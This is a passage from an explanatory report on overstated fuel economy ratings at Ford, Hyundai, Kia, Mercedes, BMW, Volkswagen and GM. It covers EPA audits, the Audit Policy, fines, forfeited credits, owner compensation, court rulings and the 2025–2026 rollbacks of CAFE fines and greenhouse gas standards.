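Ford reported the first two closures in its annual filing, which Jalopnik's *Feds End Ford Criminal Probe Over Emissions* quotes. EPA's decision, which got much less attention, appears in a footnote to the Sixth Circuit's *In re Ford Motor Company F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy Marketing* (2023), an appeals court ruling against truck owners who had sued Ford.

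EPA's list of corrected labels, last updated in August 2024, contains no Ford correction after the one in 2014.

Ford told the Associated Press (2021) that the first two closures were consistent with its own finding that "we appropriately completed our certification processes". Ford may be right, but a decision not to prosecute is weak evidence that its road loads were accurate. A criminal fraud case would normally require proof of intent, so prosecutors could have dropped the case even if the road loads were wrong.

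EPA's decision is better evidence, because EPA can require a lower fuel economy figure on a label, as it did with Ford in 2014, without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. If it had found a large error in the figures for the Ranger or the F-150, Ford's full-size pickup, it would have had a strong reason to act. But EPA doesn't seem to have published any findings, so it isn't clear whether it tested the trucks, accepted the results of Ford's investigation or found a difference that was too small to matter.

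The truck owners had coastdown tests done on a 2018 F-150 and a 2019 Ranger and claimed that both trucks had more resistance than Ford had reported. They calculated that the F-150 should be rated at 20.0 mpg combined instead of 22, and the Ranger at 20.6 instead of 22. Their complaint, as summarised in *In re Ford Motor Co. F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy Marketing* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), alleged that the F-150's true mileage was 15% lower than reported on the highway and 10% lower in the city. A road-load error would produce this pattern of a larger gap on the highway than in the city.

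If the owners were right, an F-150 driver would use about 68 more gallons a year than the label implied. The owners also alleged that Ford had reused its 2018 test data for the 2019 and 2020 F-150s, so one error could have affected three model years. They put sales for the 2018 and 2019 model years at about a million trucks.

These results deserve some caution. The owners wanted to win a lawsuit, and the courts dismissed it on legal grounds without deciding whether the tests were sound. EPA closed its case about 18 months after the owners filed the complaint containing these claims. That was plenty of time to check them, and a 2 mpg error in such a popular truck would have been serious.

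### What a manufacturer gains by reporting itself

EPA has a general policy for companies that report their own violations of environmental law. Its formal title is "Incentives for Self-Policing", but most people call it the Audit Policy. EPA divides civil penalties into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to take back what the company gained from it. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for seriousness, although EPA can still recover the gain. The conditions are:

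- The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
- No law required the monitoring that revealed it.
- The company told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering it.
- It did so before EPA or another regulator would probably have found out.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
- It acts to prevent a recurrence.
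- It hasn't had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or a pattern of them across several facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm, presented no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't break an order or a consent agreement.
- The company cooperates with EPA.

A company that misses only the first condition still gets a 75% reduction. EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution if a company meets the other conditions and acts in good faith.

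The potential benefit for a carmaker is large. Under the theory that the government used against Hyundai and Kia later in 2014, Ford could have faced a maximum penalty of $37,500 a car, or $7.5 billion for its 200,000 cars. A court would almost certainly have imposed far less, but Ford paid no fine.

It is unclear whether EPA applied the Audit Policy to Ford. Ford's 2014 report seems to meet the first condition, because the company found the error through its regular checks of production cars. Ford is less likely to have met the deadlines, which run from when anyone at the company has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Ford saw the mismatch in October 2013 but didn't confirm it until March 2014. Even if we count from March 31, the new labels came 73 days later.

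The 2018 case is even harder to reconcile with the 21-day limit. At least 141 days passed between the employees' report and Ford's disclosure to EPA. Ford could argue that a concern about a model wasn't yet a reasonable basis for suspecting a violation and that it needed the investigators to find out, but a company that waits until it is sure may miss the deadline.

EPA originally allowed only 10 days for disclosure. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures were late, and EPA extended the limit to 21 days when it revised the policy in 2000. Even 21 days is short for a problem like Ford's, which took months of track and laboratory work to confirm.

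A manufacturer also takes risks by coming forward. The policy limits what EPA recommends, but the Justice Department decides for itself whether to prosecute. It opened its investigation of Ford within about two months of the company's disclosure. Private lawyers filed more than 20 class actions before any investigation had finished, according to *Ford F-150 and Ranger Fuel Economy Lawsuit Ends*.

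Keeping quiet is also risky. If a manufacturer intentionally submits false or misleading information, EPA can void the certificates that depend on it, and the company can face criminal penalties. Once Ford's employees had reported their concerns internally, the company couldn't count on keeping the matter private, because those employees could also go to the government.

### Was internal reporting enough?

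Ford's own track test in 2013 found an error that EPA had missed when it tested the C-Max, which is a point in favour of internal reporting. Ford's engineers had access to the model, the wind-tunnel data and the coastdown results. EPA normally sees only the final coefficients, and a number that is 5% too low doesn't look wrong by itself.

Employees can also notice problems that a comparison between cars would miss, such as an error that affects every car equally. An engineer who knows someone changed the conversion has reason to ask why.

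But the 2014 correction came late, as the affected cars had been on sale since model year 2013. One coastdown test of a representative Fusion Hybrid before launch could have exposed the mismatch. Ford then promised better validation, but less than five years after the Fusion test, its employees were again questioning its road-load modelling.

Some Ford employees still distrusted the method after the company had promised to improve it, but the evidence doesn't show that the same error had returned, or that it returned because nobody outside Ford was checking. None of the three US agencies took action over the 2018 concerns, which may have been a false alarm or may have involved an error too small to justify a new label.

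EPA also audited the road loads of production cars each year and was supposed to oversee Ford's new validation tests. But a model that slightly underestimated every Ford's road load could pass all of those audits, because EPA allows some difference between its own result and the reported figure.

EPA could look for this kind of bias by asking a manufacturer for the modelled and measured road loads of every car the manufacturer has used to validate its model. If the model were sound, its figures should be too high for some cars and too low for others. If they were 2% too low for 18 cars out of 20, the model would be biased, even though no single car would fail an audit.

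Employee reports can't replace such checks, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to raise it. An internal report reaches EPA only if the company passes it on or the employee takes it outside the company. Ford took five months to pass on the 2018 report, and by then the Ranger was in showrooms.

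## Audits of production cars: Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Volkswagen and General Motors

EPA can test cars that are already on sale, so it doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's prototype or on a report from inside the company. Between 2014 and 2024, tests and investigations of such cars exposed overstated fuel economy at Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Volkswagen and General Motors (GM).

A prototype can differ from the production car even if everyone is honest. Suppose the maker of the imaginary sedan certifies it and then switches to a cheaper tyre with 10% more rolling resistance. On NHTSA's estimate, every car sold with the new tyres will get about 1.3% fewer miles per gallon than the prototype did. EPA could not detect the change by retesting the prototype, because it still has the old tyres. He and Jin similarly conclude from a 1978 Chrysler pollution recall that engines and emission controls can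 perform very differently in use from their prototype design.

The manufacturer also builds and prepares the prototype, knowing that EPA may ask for it, but has much less control over a car that EPA borrows from a customer.

But if technicians set the dynamometer with the manufacturer's coefficients, even a production car will give the same inflated result as the prototype. A road-load audit avoids this, but it can't detect a problem in the engine or transmission software, so EPA needs more than one kind of test.

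### Mercedes-Benz and BMW

In 2014, EPA required Mercedes-Benz and BMW to lower fuel economy ratings after audits. The Mercedes model was the C300 4-matic, a four-wheel-drive sedan, from model years 2013 and 2014. EPA said its audit results differed from those Mercedes had submitted for certification. Mercedes ran new tests under EPA's oversight, and EPA ran its own in Ann Arbor.

When EPA audited BMW's 2014 Minis, the three-door Cooper's road load exceeded the agency's "audit criteria". New laboratory tests with the audited road loads showed that the cars still met the pollution limits, but that their mpg figures were too high.

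The last two columns show how much more fuel each car uses at the new rating than at the old one.

| Model | City mpg | Highway mpg | Combined mpg | Extra gallons per 100 city miles | Extra gallons per 100 highway miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes C300 4-matic, flexible-fuel version | 20 → 19 | 27 → 26 | 22 → 22 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Mercedes C300 4-matic, low-emission version (PZEV) | 20 → 19 | 29 → 28 | 23 → 22 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
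| Mini Cooper, manual | 30 → 29 | 42 → 40 | 34 → 33 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Mini Cooper, semi-automatic | 29 → 28 | 40 → 39 | 33 → 32 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mini Cooper S, manual | 25 → 24 | 38 → 34 | 29 → 28 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Mini Cooper S, semi-automatic | 27 → 26 | 38 → 35 | 31 → 30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The ratings for both versions of the Cooper S fell much more on the highway than in the city, which is the usual sign of a road-load error. The Mercedes's city rating instead fell by a larger percentage than its highway rating, and EPA hasn't explained whether road load was the problem. Rounding makes it hard to conclude much from changes of 1 mpg, though.

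None of these errors was close to the worst ones at Hyundai and Kia. But someone who bought a manual Cooper S for long highway trips would have used nearly 12% more fuel than the old highway rating implied.

### The unpublished tolerance

EPA doesn't seem to have published the number it uses in its "audit criteria". The decree from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that required Hyundai and Kia to audit their own cars doesn't contain one either.

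The Mini labels give a rough upper limit on EPA's threshold. Reversing the two-test label equation implies that the manual Cooper S used about 0.24 more gallons per 100 miles in the highway test. If the car turns 25% of its fuel's energy into motion, that corresponds to about 10 pounds of extra resistance, or 12% of the imaginary sedan's road load at 50 mph, so the threshold was probably below 12%. The semi-automatic Cooper's 1 mpg change would correspond to only about 2 pounds, but because of rounding, the real difference could have been anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large.

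The closest published figure is the 3% that applies when manufacturers repeat their own mpg tests, though there is no evidence that EPA uses it for audits. If EPA allowed a 3% error in highway mpg, the imaginary sedan's reported road load could be about 5% too low, which would be enough to raise its highway sticker from 34 to 35 mpg.

EPA has a good reason to keep the tolerance private, because a manufacturer that knew it could understate its road loads by slightly less. But this secrecy prevents anyone outside the agency from knowing how accurate a passing car's reported road load is. It might be 1% too low, or 8%. EPA could fix much of this by publishing the audit results. If most manufacturers' cars had 4% more road load than reported, that would be useful to know even if every car had passed.

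### Volkswagen's gasoline cars

In some of the Volkswagen group's gasoline cars, software made the automatic transmission change gear differently during the prescribed test than in normal driving. This sometimes improved fuel economy and CO2 emissions in the test. EPA and the California Air Resources Board discovered the software, which a road-load audit couldn't have found, while investigating the group's diesel cars.

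EPA hasn't described the shifting pattern. An engine usually burns less fuel in a higher gear because it turns more slowly, but the car accelerates less strongly. A transmission that shifts up earlier during the test than on the road can therefore produce a good mpg result in the test and give customers stronger acceleration when they drive.

In 2019 EPA required new labels for Audi, Bentley, Porsche and Volkswagen models from model years 2013 to 2017. EPA's list has 39 entries, some of which cover two model years. The combined rating fell by 1 mpg for 23 entries and stayed the same for the other 16. The largest change was to the 2016 Porsche Cayenne's city rating, which fell from 19 to 17 mpg.

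City ratings fell in 24 entries and highway ratings in only 10. We would expect this from a change in gear-shifting, because a car shifts far more often in stop-and-go driving than at a steady speed.

The changes were small in mpg but mattered more in gallons, because most of these cars already used a lot of fuel. The 12-cylinder Bentley Flying Spur went from 15 to 14 mpg combined, which adds about 71 gallons over 15,000 miles. The manual Mini Cooper S also lost 1 mpg, from 29 to 28, which adds only about 18 gallons over the same distance. Rounding affects both estimates, and the true difference for the Bentley could be much smaller.

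Testing a customer's Audi in Ann Arbor would probably have missed the problem too. The car had the same software as the one Volkswagen certified, so its transmission would have performed just as well on the standard cycles. To notice the difference, testers would have had to examine the software or drive the car in a way the software would not recognize as a test.

According to He and Jin, the diesel case began with independent projects that tested cars on real roads, followed by California's own tests. Investigators found the gasoline problem while they were already examining Volkswagen's software, not through EPA's routine checks.

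### General Motors

The GM case involved far more vehicles. On 3 July 2024, EPA announced that about 5.9 million GM pickups and SUVs from model years 2012 to 2018 emitted on average over 10% more CO2 than the company had reported (*General Motors Agrees to Retire 50 million Metric Tons*, 2024).

Manufacturers had to test cars after one year and again after four years on the road, and send the results to EPA. EPA also tested customers' cars itself. Both sets of tests showed the excess, so GM's own results contradicted the figures it had submitted when the vehicles were new.

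| Vehicles | Engine | Model years | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Equinox and Captiva, GMC Terrain (front-wheel drive) | 2.4 litres | 2012–2017 | 1,307,946 |
| Full-size pickups and SUVs, including the Chevrolet Silverado and Tahoe | 5.3 litres | 2012–2014 | 972,895 |
| Cadillac Escalade and GMC Yukon | 6.2 litres | 2012–2014 | 75,100 |
| Full-size pickups and SUVs, including the Chevrolet Silverado and Tahoe | 5.3 litres | 2014–2018 | 3,131,011 |
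| Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra | 4.3 litres | 2014–2018 | 396,340 |

These vehicles came from 43 test groups, which averaged about 137,000 vehicles each. The newer 5.3-litre trucks made up more than half of the vehicles.

A vehicle that emits 10% more CO2 also burns 10% more gasoline. The error on the sticker would be slightly smaller, about 9%, because the label equations add a fixed amount of fuel that the error doesn't affect. A pickup labelled 20 mpg should then have been rated about 18.3 mpg, and over 15,000 miles it would burn roughly 70 more gallons than the label implies.

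GM settled by paying a penalty and giving up credits but admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by The Star's *GM to pay US$146mil penalty after US finds excess emissions* (2024), the company said it had "at all times complied" with the regulations. Earlier that year, GM had told investors in a filing that it was discussing "potential adjustments" to greenhouse gas and CAFE balances from previous years. In the same filing, it put the costs recorded so far at about $490 million, though the phrase makes the problem sound like bookkeeping.

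Krisher and Daly (2024), in *GM will pay $146m in penalties*, reported that GM spokesman Bill Grotz attributed the problem to a change that EPA made to its test procedures in 2016. A new procedure can produce a higher fuel consumption result for a 2012 truck even if the truck burns no more fuel than before. Grotz may have meant EPA's coastdown guidance of 2015, which took effect with model year 2017. If testers measured the older trucks' road loads by the stricter method, some of the gap would come from choices that the earlier procedure had left to GM.

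This is possible, but EPA named only some of GM's vehicles. A procedure that applied to everyone can't fully explain that unless GM had used the earlier freedom more aggressively on those models. It's also unclear which road loads the testers used. If they had used GM's original coefficients, the tests wouldn't have revealed a road-load error, and the excess must have come from something else.

Wear is an unlikely cause, at least for the one-year tests. Under EPA's mileage correction, customers' cars should do slightly better than a certification car with 4,000 miles on it, but these did more than 10% worse.

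David Cooke of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that GM could have missed a problem that affected so many vehicles. "You don't just make a more than 10% rounding error," he told Krisher and Daly. The gap is large, as he says, but its size doesn't establish when GM noticed it or whether anyone intended it. EPA decided it didn't need to make a formal finding on the cause, because GM had agreed to address the excess emissions.

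The first one-year tests of 2012 models would have taken place around 2013. If they already showed the excess, GM and EPA had evidence of it before GM built most of the vehicles in the table. EPA hasn't published the dates of the individual results.

### Why GM's labels stayed the same

EPA didn't require GM to change its window stickers, and Krisher and Daly's report gives no reason for the decision. It seems to conflict with EPA's usual policy of requiring a correction when new information shows that a label value is too high. GM was still not on EPA's list of corrected labels when the agency updated it in August 2024, a month after the settlement.

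The age of the vehicles doesn't fully explain it. By July 2024 almost all of them must have been sold, so hardly any stickers were left to replace. But many of the Volkswagen group's cars had also been sold by 2019, and EPA still corrected their ratings, including those on the government's fuel economy website, where buyers of used cars can look them up.

A more plausible reason, though still a guess, is that EPA lacked the numbers to correct each rating. An average excess of 10% across dozens of versions isn't enough to correct any one of them. For the Mini and the Mercedes, EPA and the manufacturer had retested the affected models to find new city and highway values. Doing the same for GM's trucks would have taken a lot of laboratory time, and EPA had already decided not to determine the cause. The outcome is poor for anyone who now compares a used Silverado with a rival whose rating is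 correct.

### Who tests customers' cars

Manufacturers do most of the in-use testing, through a verification programme and a confirmatory programme. EPA publishes the results, without confidential and personal information, in *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data*. A car driven 15,000 miles a year would have about 15,000 miles on it at the first round of tests and 60,000 at the second.

The GM case suggests that it is useful to ask companies to re-test their own cars. If a manufacturer submits one figure for a new truck and a different one for the same truck a year later, EPA has evidence against the manufacturer. The weakness is that the same company runs both tests, and if it makes the same mistake in each, the results will agree.

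EPA's own programme is much smaller. The agency borrows cars and small trucks from private owners and tests about 150 a year in Ann Arbor, according to EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*. That is close to the 123 vehicles with valid confirmatory results in 2019, but in-use testing has to cover several model years. If EPA tested three cars of each type, it would cover 50 types a year, and it certifies about 600 test groups.

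EPA's contractor uses Michigan's vehicle registration records to find owners of a particular model. It writes to 25 to 50 of them, chosen at random from those who live within about 70 miles of Ann Arbor. Owners can refuse, and EPA usually offers those who take part an incentive, such as $20 a day and a loan car.

Random selection stops the manufacturer from choosing the car, but the sample doesn't represent the whole country. All the cars come from one part of Michigan, and people who look after their cars may be more willing to lend them to a government laboratory. The second bias should favour the manufacturer in fuel economy tests, which makes a bad result more convincing.

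In-use testing is also expensive, because the agency has to recruit owners, compensate them and provide loaner cars. He and Jin argue that it is still worthwhile, partly because it deters manufacturers from using parts that won't last. Their argument is about pollution controls and is weaker for fuel economy. A faulty catalytic converter can lead to an expensive recall, but GM's trucks stayed on the road because nobody could repair them.

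### After the 2026 repeal

EPA's repeal of the greenhouse gas standard took effect on 20 April 2026. According to EPA's fact sheet, it ended the credit system and the requirements for manufacturers to measure and report greenhouse gases. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes that the repeal also covers vehicles from earlier model years. GM and its competitors therefore no longer have to report CO2 under that programme, even for trucks they sold while the standard was in force.

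Pollution limits remain, so EPA and the manufacturers still have a reason to test customers' cars. J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* confirms that CAFE testing and the fuel economy label rules also remain in place. It is less clear whether anyone will keep comparing the fuel use of customers' cars with the reported figures. EPA wrote in the final rule that it would do confirmatory and in-use testing of heavier vehicles "only in relation to the EPA criteria pollutant program", which covers conventional pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. That statement doesn't apply to ordinary cars and light trucks.

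EPA could continue the comparison at little extra cost when a customer's car is already in the laboratory for a pollution test, because the same exhaust can also provide an mpg figure. But GM's error was found through a comparison with its greenhouse gas compliance reports, which manufacturers no longer have to file, so EPA would have to use CAFE or label data instead. If it found another gap of 10%, there would be no greenhouse gas credits to take back. The most direct remedy left would be a corrected label, which EPA didn't require from GM.

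## Fines, forfeited credits and payments to owners

Hyundai and Kia agreed in 2014 to pay a civil fine of $100 million, at the time the largest in Clean Air Act history, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia*. That is about $85 for each of the 1,181,776 cars in the government's complaint. The companies also gave up greenhouse gas credits worth more than $200 million and committed about $50 million to better testing, but only the fine was a punishment in the ordinary sense.

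### Civil fines

Hyundai and Kia's fine was about 0.2% of the Clean Air Act's maximum, which was $37,500 for each car sold without a valid certificate. The act requires courts to consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, what the company gained from it, how large the company's business is and what it did to remedy the violation. Hyundai and Kia had corrected their labels and begun compensating owners two years before the settlement, which would have helped them in court.

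California received $6,343,400 of the $100 million. That is exactly $50 a car for 126,868 cars, and $50 a car is what the California Air Resources Board could claim under state law. The state therefore seems to have collected its full penalty, while the federal government accepted a tiny fraction of the penalty it could have claimed.

GM paid NHTSA about $146 million in 2024 on a different basis, the CAFE law, which charged manufacturers whose fleets missed the standard. The magazine Reason quotes the rate as $5 for each 0.1 mpg of shortfall, which the Transportation Department could raise to $10. This was multiplied by the number of cars, so a manufacturer whose fleet of a million cars missed the standard by 1 mpg would have owed $50 million at the lower rate.

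GM's corrected figures fell short of the fuel economy standard, so it owed the money whether or not anyone had meant to mislead the government. The payment comes to about $25 for each of the 5.9 million vehicles. GM might have owed much of it even if it had reported accurate figures from the start.

Ford paid no federal fine for the C-Max in 2013 or for the six models it relabelled in 2014.

### Forfeited credits

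Under the former greenhouse gas standard, a manufacturer earned one credit for each metric ton its fleet's emissions were below the target. It could save its credits, sell them or use them to cover a shortfall. Hyundai and Kia had understated their fleets' emissions by about 4.75 million metric tons, so they gave up 4.75 million credits.

EPA said forfeiting the credits put the companies "in the place they would have been" with accurate reports. Suppose a company reports a surplus of 10 million tons when its true surplus is 5.25 million. It receives 10 million credits, forfeits 4.75 million and keeps 5.25 million, the same number as an honest company with the same cars.

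The forfeiture is therefore closer to returning money than to paying a fine. It could still hurt a company that had planned its future models around the extra credits. But Hyundai and Kia could use those credits until the settlement, and EPA's account mentions no interest charge.

EPA's estimate of "in excess of $200 million" works out to about $42 a credit, or $169 a car. This is only a rough valuation because the price of credits depended on what other manufacturers would pay.

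The number of credits can also be used to estimate how much extra fuel the cars would burn. Each car accounted for about four tons of unreported CO2 over its lifetime. Burning a gallon of gasoline emits 8,887 grams of CO2, so four tons is about 450 gallons, which would cost the owner nearly $1,700 at $3.70 a gallon.

GM retired 50 million credits, more than ten times as many as Hyundai and Kia did. That is 8.5 tons of carbon dioxide for each vehicle, or the emissions from roughly 950 gallons of gasoline. At Hyundai and Kia's $42 a credit, GM's credits would have been worth $2.1 billion, but in a filing earlier that year GM had recorded costs of only about $490 million for the whole matter. The price of credits could have changed a great deal in ten years, and a company with a large stock may not have been able to sell it all at the market price.

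### Corrective measures

EPA put the cost of Hyundai and Kia's corrective measures and audits at about $50 million, or $42 a car. This extra spending also improved the companies' testing operation, and they should probably have been spending some of the money already. EPA estimated that its own checks on all manufacturers cost $11.7 million a year, so $50 million would have paid for more than four years of them.

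### What owners received

Hyundai and Kia began compensating owners as soon as they lowered their ratings in November 2012. Work Truck's *Hyundai and Kia to Adjust Fuel Economy Ratings* (2012) describes the method. The companies gave each owner a debit card and calculated the payment from the miles driven, the old and new combined ratings and the local fuel price. They then added 15% for the inconvenience:

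payment = 1.15 × miles × (1 / new mpg − 1 / old mpg) × price per gallon

An Elantra whose combined rating fell from 33 to 32 mpg needs 14.2 more gallons to cover 15,000 miles in a year than at the old rating. At $3.70 a gallon, that fuel costs $52.56, and the extra 15% brings the owner's payment to about $60. The owner of a Kia Soul whose rating fell from 29 to 25 mpg would get about $352 for the same mileage and fuel price.

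Owners could claim again for as long as they kept the car. If all 900,000 of them had driven 15,000 miles a year and claimed every time, the programme would have cost roughly $90 million a year, nearly as much as the civil fine.

Ford instead made one-time payments in 2013, giving C-Max Hybrid buyers $550 and lessees $325. Autoblog calculated that these would total between $10.4 million and $17.6 million for the 32,000 cars, depending on how many were leased.

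Ford described the payment as the average fuel cost of the difference between the two labels. A drop from 47 to 43 mpg costs about $110 a year at 15,000 miles and $3.70 a gallon, so Ford's payments covered roughly five years of extra fuel for a buyer and three for a lessee.

The 2014 payments follow a similar pattern. The table uses the amounts in Automotive Fleet's *Ford Restates Fuel Ratings for Six Vehicles* (2014) and the same assumptions about mileage and fuel price.

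| Model | Buyers | Lessees | Extra fuel cost a year | Years covered for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln MKZ Hybrid | $1,050 | $625 | $227 | 4.6 |
| Fusion Hybrid | $775 | $450 | $141 | 5.5 |
| C-Max Hybrid | $475 | $300 | $97 | 4.9 |
| Fiesta SFE, automatic | $450 | $275 | $102 | 4.4 |
| Fiesta, automatic | $250 | $150 | $56 | 4.5 |
| Fiesta SFE, manual | $200 | $125 | $42 | 4.8 |

Buyers of the plug-in C-Max Energi received $775, and buyers of the plug-in Fusion Energi received $850. Someone who bought a C-Max Hybrid early in 2013 could have received both the $550 and $475 payments.

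Ford's method was simpler for owners, who didn't have to record their mileage, but the Hyundai and Kia formula was more generous to people who drove a lot or kept their cars for a long time. Under that formula, the C-Max owner would have received about $126 a year, and the total would have passed Ford's $550 during the fifth year.

Both methods relied on the combined rating, which can miss part of the error. The ordinary manual Fiesta's highway rating fell by 2 mpg, but its combined rating stayed at 31, so its owners received no payment. An owner who drove 15,000 highway miles in a year would have spent about $81 more on fuel than the old highway rating implied.

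Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to pay $96.5 million to owners of about 98,000 gasoline cars with overstated ratings, an average of nearly $1,000 per car. GM's settlement in 2024 included no payment to owners. GM owners would have received nothing under Ford's or Hyundai's method either, because GM did not have to lower any ratings.

### The class settlement and its appeals

Many Hyundai and Kia owners sued despite the reimbursement programme. In December 2013 the companies agreed to a nationwide class settlement worth up to $395 million, which let owners take a lump sum instead of filing repeated claims. The average lump sum was about $353 for a Hyundai and $667 for a Kia. Owners could also stay in the reimbursement programme, or choose a larger credit towards dealer services or a new car.

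The full $395 million would be about $439 for each of the 900,000 cars. The actual cost depended on how many owners came forward and which option they chose.

Some class members objected, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In January 2018 a three-judge panel threw out the class certification. It held that the trial judge should have examined how consumer law differed between states before treating owners nationwide as one group.

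In June 2019, a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges reversed that decision and upheld the settlement, more than six years after the companies lowered their ratings. The judges reasoned that California law could cover the whole class because the objectors hadn't shown that another state's law should apply.

### Claims by the states

State attorneys general can sue over misleading advertising without proving a violation of the Clean Air Act. In October 2016 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay $41.2 million to 33 states and the District of Columbia to settle such claims. That is about $46 for each of the 900,000 cars, although some were in states that didn't take part.

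Ford reached a similar settlement in May 2022 and paid $19.2 million to 40 states and other jurisdictions. The attorneys general objected to how Ford had advertised the mileage of the 2013 and 2014 C-Max Hybrids and accused it of overstating how much its Super Duty pickups could carry. The single payment covered both complaints, so there is no reliable way to calculate an amount per C-Max.

Ford settled the C-Max claim even though EPA's rules had allowed the car's original label.

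### Whether federal law blocks owners' suits

The Sixth Circuit limited such claims in 2023, when it ruled against owners of Ford F-150 and Ranger trucks. The owners had sued under state law, alleging that Ford gave EPA false road-load figures and then advertised the inflated mileage. The court held that federal law barred the suit, reasoning that the owners were in effect accusing Ford of deceiving EPA and that Congress had left it to EPA to detect and punish such deception.

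A good argument for this result is that juries in different states could otherwise reach different answers about an F-150's true road load, and all of those answers could conflict with the rating that federal rules require in Ford's advertisements.

However, the court put a lot of trust in EPA's supervision, considering how few results the agency checks. An owner who pays for a coastdown test and finds an error can report it to EPA, but may have no remedy if the agency doesn't act.

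The decision binds federal courts only in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Its reasoning also seems weaker where EPA has already found the rating wrong, as it had with Hyundai and Kia, because owners can then win without contradicting the agency.

### What the correction did to prices

A false rating can also affect how much buyers pay for a car. Economists usually find this effect hard to measure because efficient cars also differ from inefficient ones in size, power and other features. The 2012 correction was a natural experiment because it changed the ratings overnight without changing the cars.

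Gillingham and colleagues used the November 2012 change in Hyundai and Kia fuel economy ratings to estimate how much buyers care about fuel costs. They compared the prices people paid for the affected models, before and after the change, with the prices of similar models whose ratings stayed the same. Manufacturers can't adjust production much in the short run, so if the affected cars became relatively cheaper, the likely reason is that buyers valued them less.

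Prices fell, but by much less than the extra fuel would cost. For each extra dollar of future fuel costs, buyers wanted only about 15 to 40 cents off the price. The calculation discounts future costs at 4% a year, because people generally value a dollar next year less than a dollar today.

At the lower rating, an Elantra owner who drives 15,000 miles a year for 13 years would spend an extra $525 on fuel, in present value. By the study's estimate, the price of a new Elantra would fall by only about $80 to $210. If buyers responded to the inflated label in the same way, they overpaid by a similar amount.

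Gillingham and colleagues interpret the result as myopia, meaning that people give too little weight to later costs. Other explanations are possible. Some buyers may never have believed the 40-mpg claim, since drivers had complained about the cars' mileage long before the correction. Those buyers would have had little reason to lower their offers when the official figure fell. Others may not have noticed a change of 1 mpg.

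The bad publicity would have had the opposite effect. If some buyers wanted a discount because they no longer trusted Hyundai or Kia, part of the fall in prices was unrelated to fuel costs, and buyers cared about them even less than the estimate suggests.

### Which sanctions remain

Congress eliminated the CAFE fine on 4 July 2025. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* explains that section 40006 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act reset the maximum fine to $0.00 and left the rest of the CAFE statute in place. A manufacturer whose fleet misses the standard still breaks the rules but owes no fine.

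NHTSA then told manufacturers that it wouldn't fine them for earlier shortfalls either, back to model year 2022, according to The Detroit News' *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025). The agency hadn't yet assessed any fines for those years. Under this policy, a case like GM's involving 2022 or later models would produce no CAFE fine.

On 2 October 2026, environmental and consumer groups sued over NHTSA's weaker CAFE standards (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback*, 2026). Even if they win, the fine for missing the standards will stay at zero unless Congress changes the law again.

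The CAFE statute has a separate penalty of up to $10,000 a day for some other violations, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §32912*. This might apply to false CAFE reports, but it is less clear that it covers a wrong window sticker, because the statute deals with labelling separately. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $3.65 million, far less than Hyundai and Kia paid.

EPA's repeal of the greenhouse gas standard removed the other main regulatory sanction. Since 20 April 2026 EPA has refused to recognise any manufacturer's credit balance, positive or negative, so companies with a surplus lost an asset and companies with a deficit no longer had to make it up. The repeal also deleted a provision that let manufacturers use credits to offset the excess emissions of cars that emitted too much CO2 on the road.

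The repeal may not last, because several groups have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists petitions from public health groups, 18 young people, a trade association for electric transport, and 24 states together with a group of cities and counties.

The young people also asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues. In June, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reported that the main carmakers' association opposed the request and warned of "disastrous consequences" if the old standards returned. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the litigation was still pending on 19 November. If the challengers win, the court or EPA will also have to decide what happens to the old credits.

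The Clean Air Act still penalizes manufacturers for each uncertified car, and this is probably the strongest sanction left. But the government may find it harder to use for fuel economy. In its case against Hyundai and Kia, the government relied on the link between road load and emissions and measured the harm in greenhouse gases. A manufacturer could now reply that its cars still met every remaining pollution limit.

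Labelling duties are largely unchanged, and National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) confirms that the repeal did not change them. Manufacturers must still test their cars, report the results, label each new car and correct the labels on unsold cars if EPA finds a lower value. EPA can still reject a company's data or require approval of its labels before sale.

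None of these duties compensates people who have already bought the car. They must rely on voluntary payments, state attorneys general or private lawsuits, and the Sixth Circuit has made those lawsuits harder to win in four states.

### Cost per vehicle

The table divides each sum by the number of vehicles in the case. The Hyundai and Kia rows use two vehicle counts because the federal complaint and the companies' relabelling covered different cars.

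| Case | Payment or loss | Vehicles | Cost per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia | Civil fine, $100 million | 1,181,776 | $85 |
| Hyundai and Kia | Forfeited credits, over $200 million | 1,181,776 | Over $169 |
| Hyundai and Kia | Corrective measures and audits, about $50 million | 1,181,776 | $42 |
| Hyundai and Kia | Class settlement, up to $395 million | About 900,000 | Up to $439 |
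| Hyundai and Kia | Settlement with the states, $41.2 million | About 900,000 | $46 |
| Ford C-Max Hybrid, 2013 | Payments to owners, $10.4–17.6 million | About 32,000 | $325 or $550 |
| Ford, six models, 2014 | Payments to owners | About 200,000 | $125 to $1,050; nothing for the ordinary manual Fiesta |
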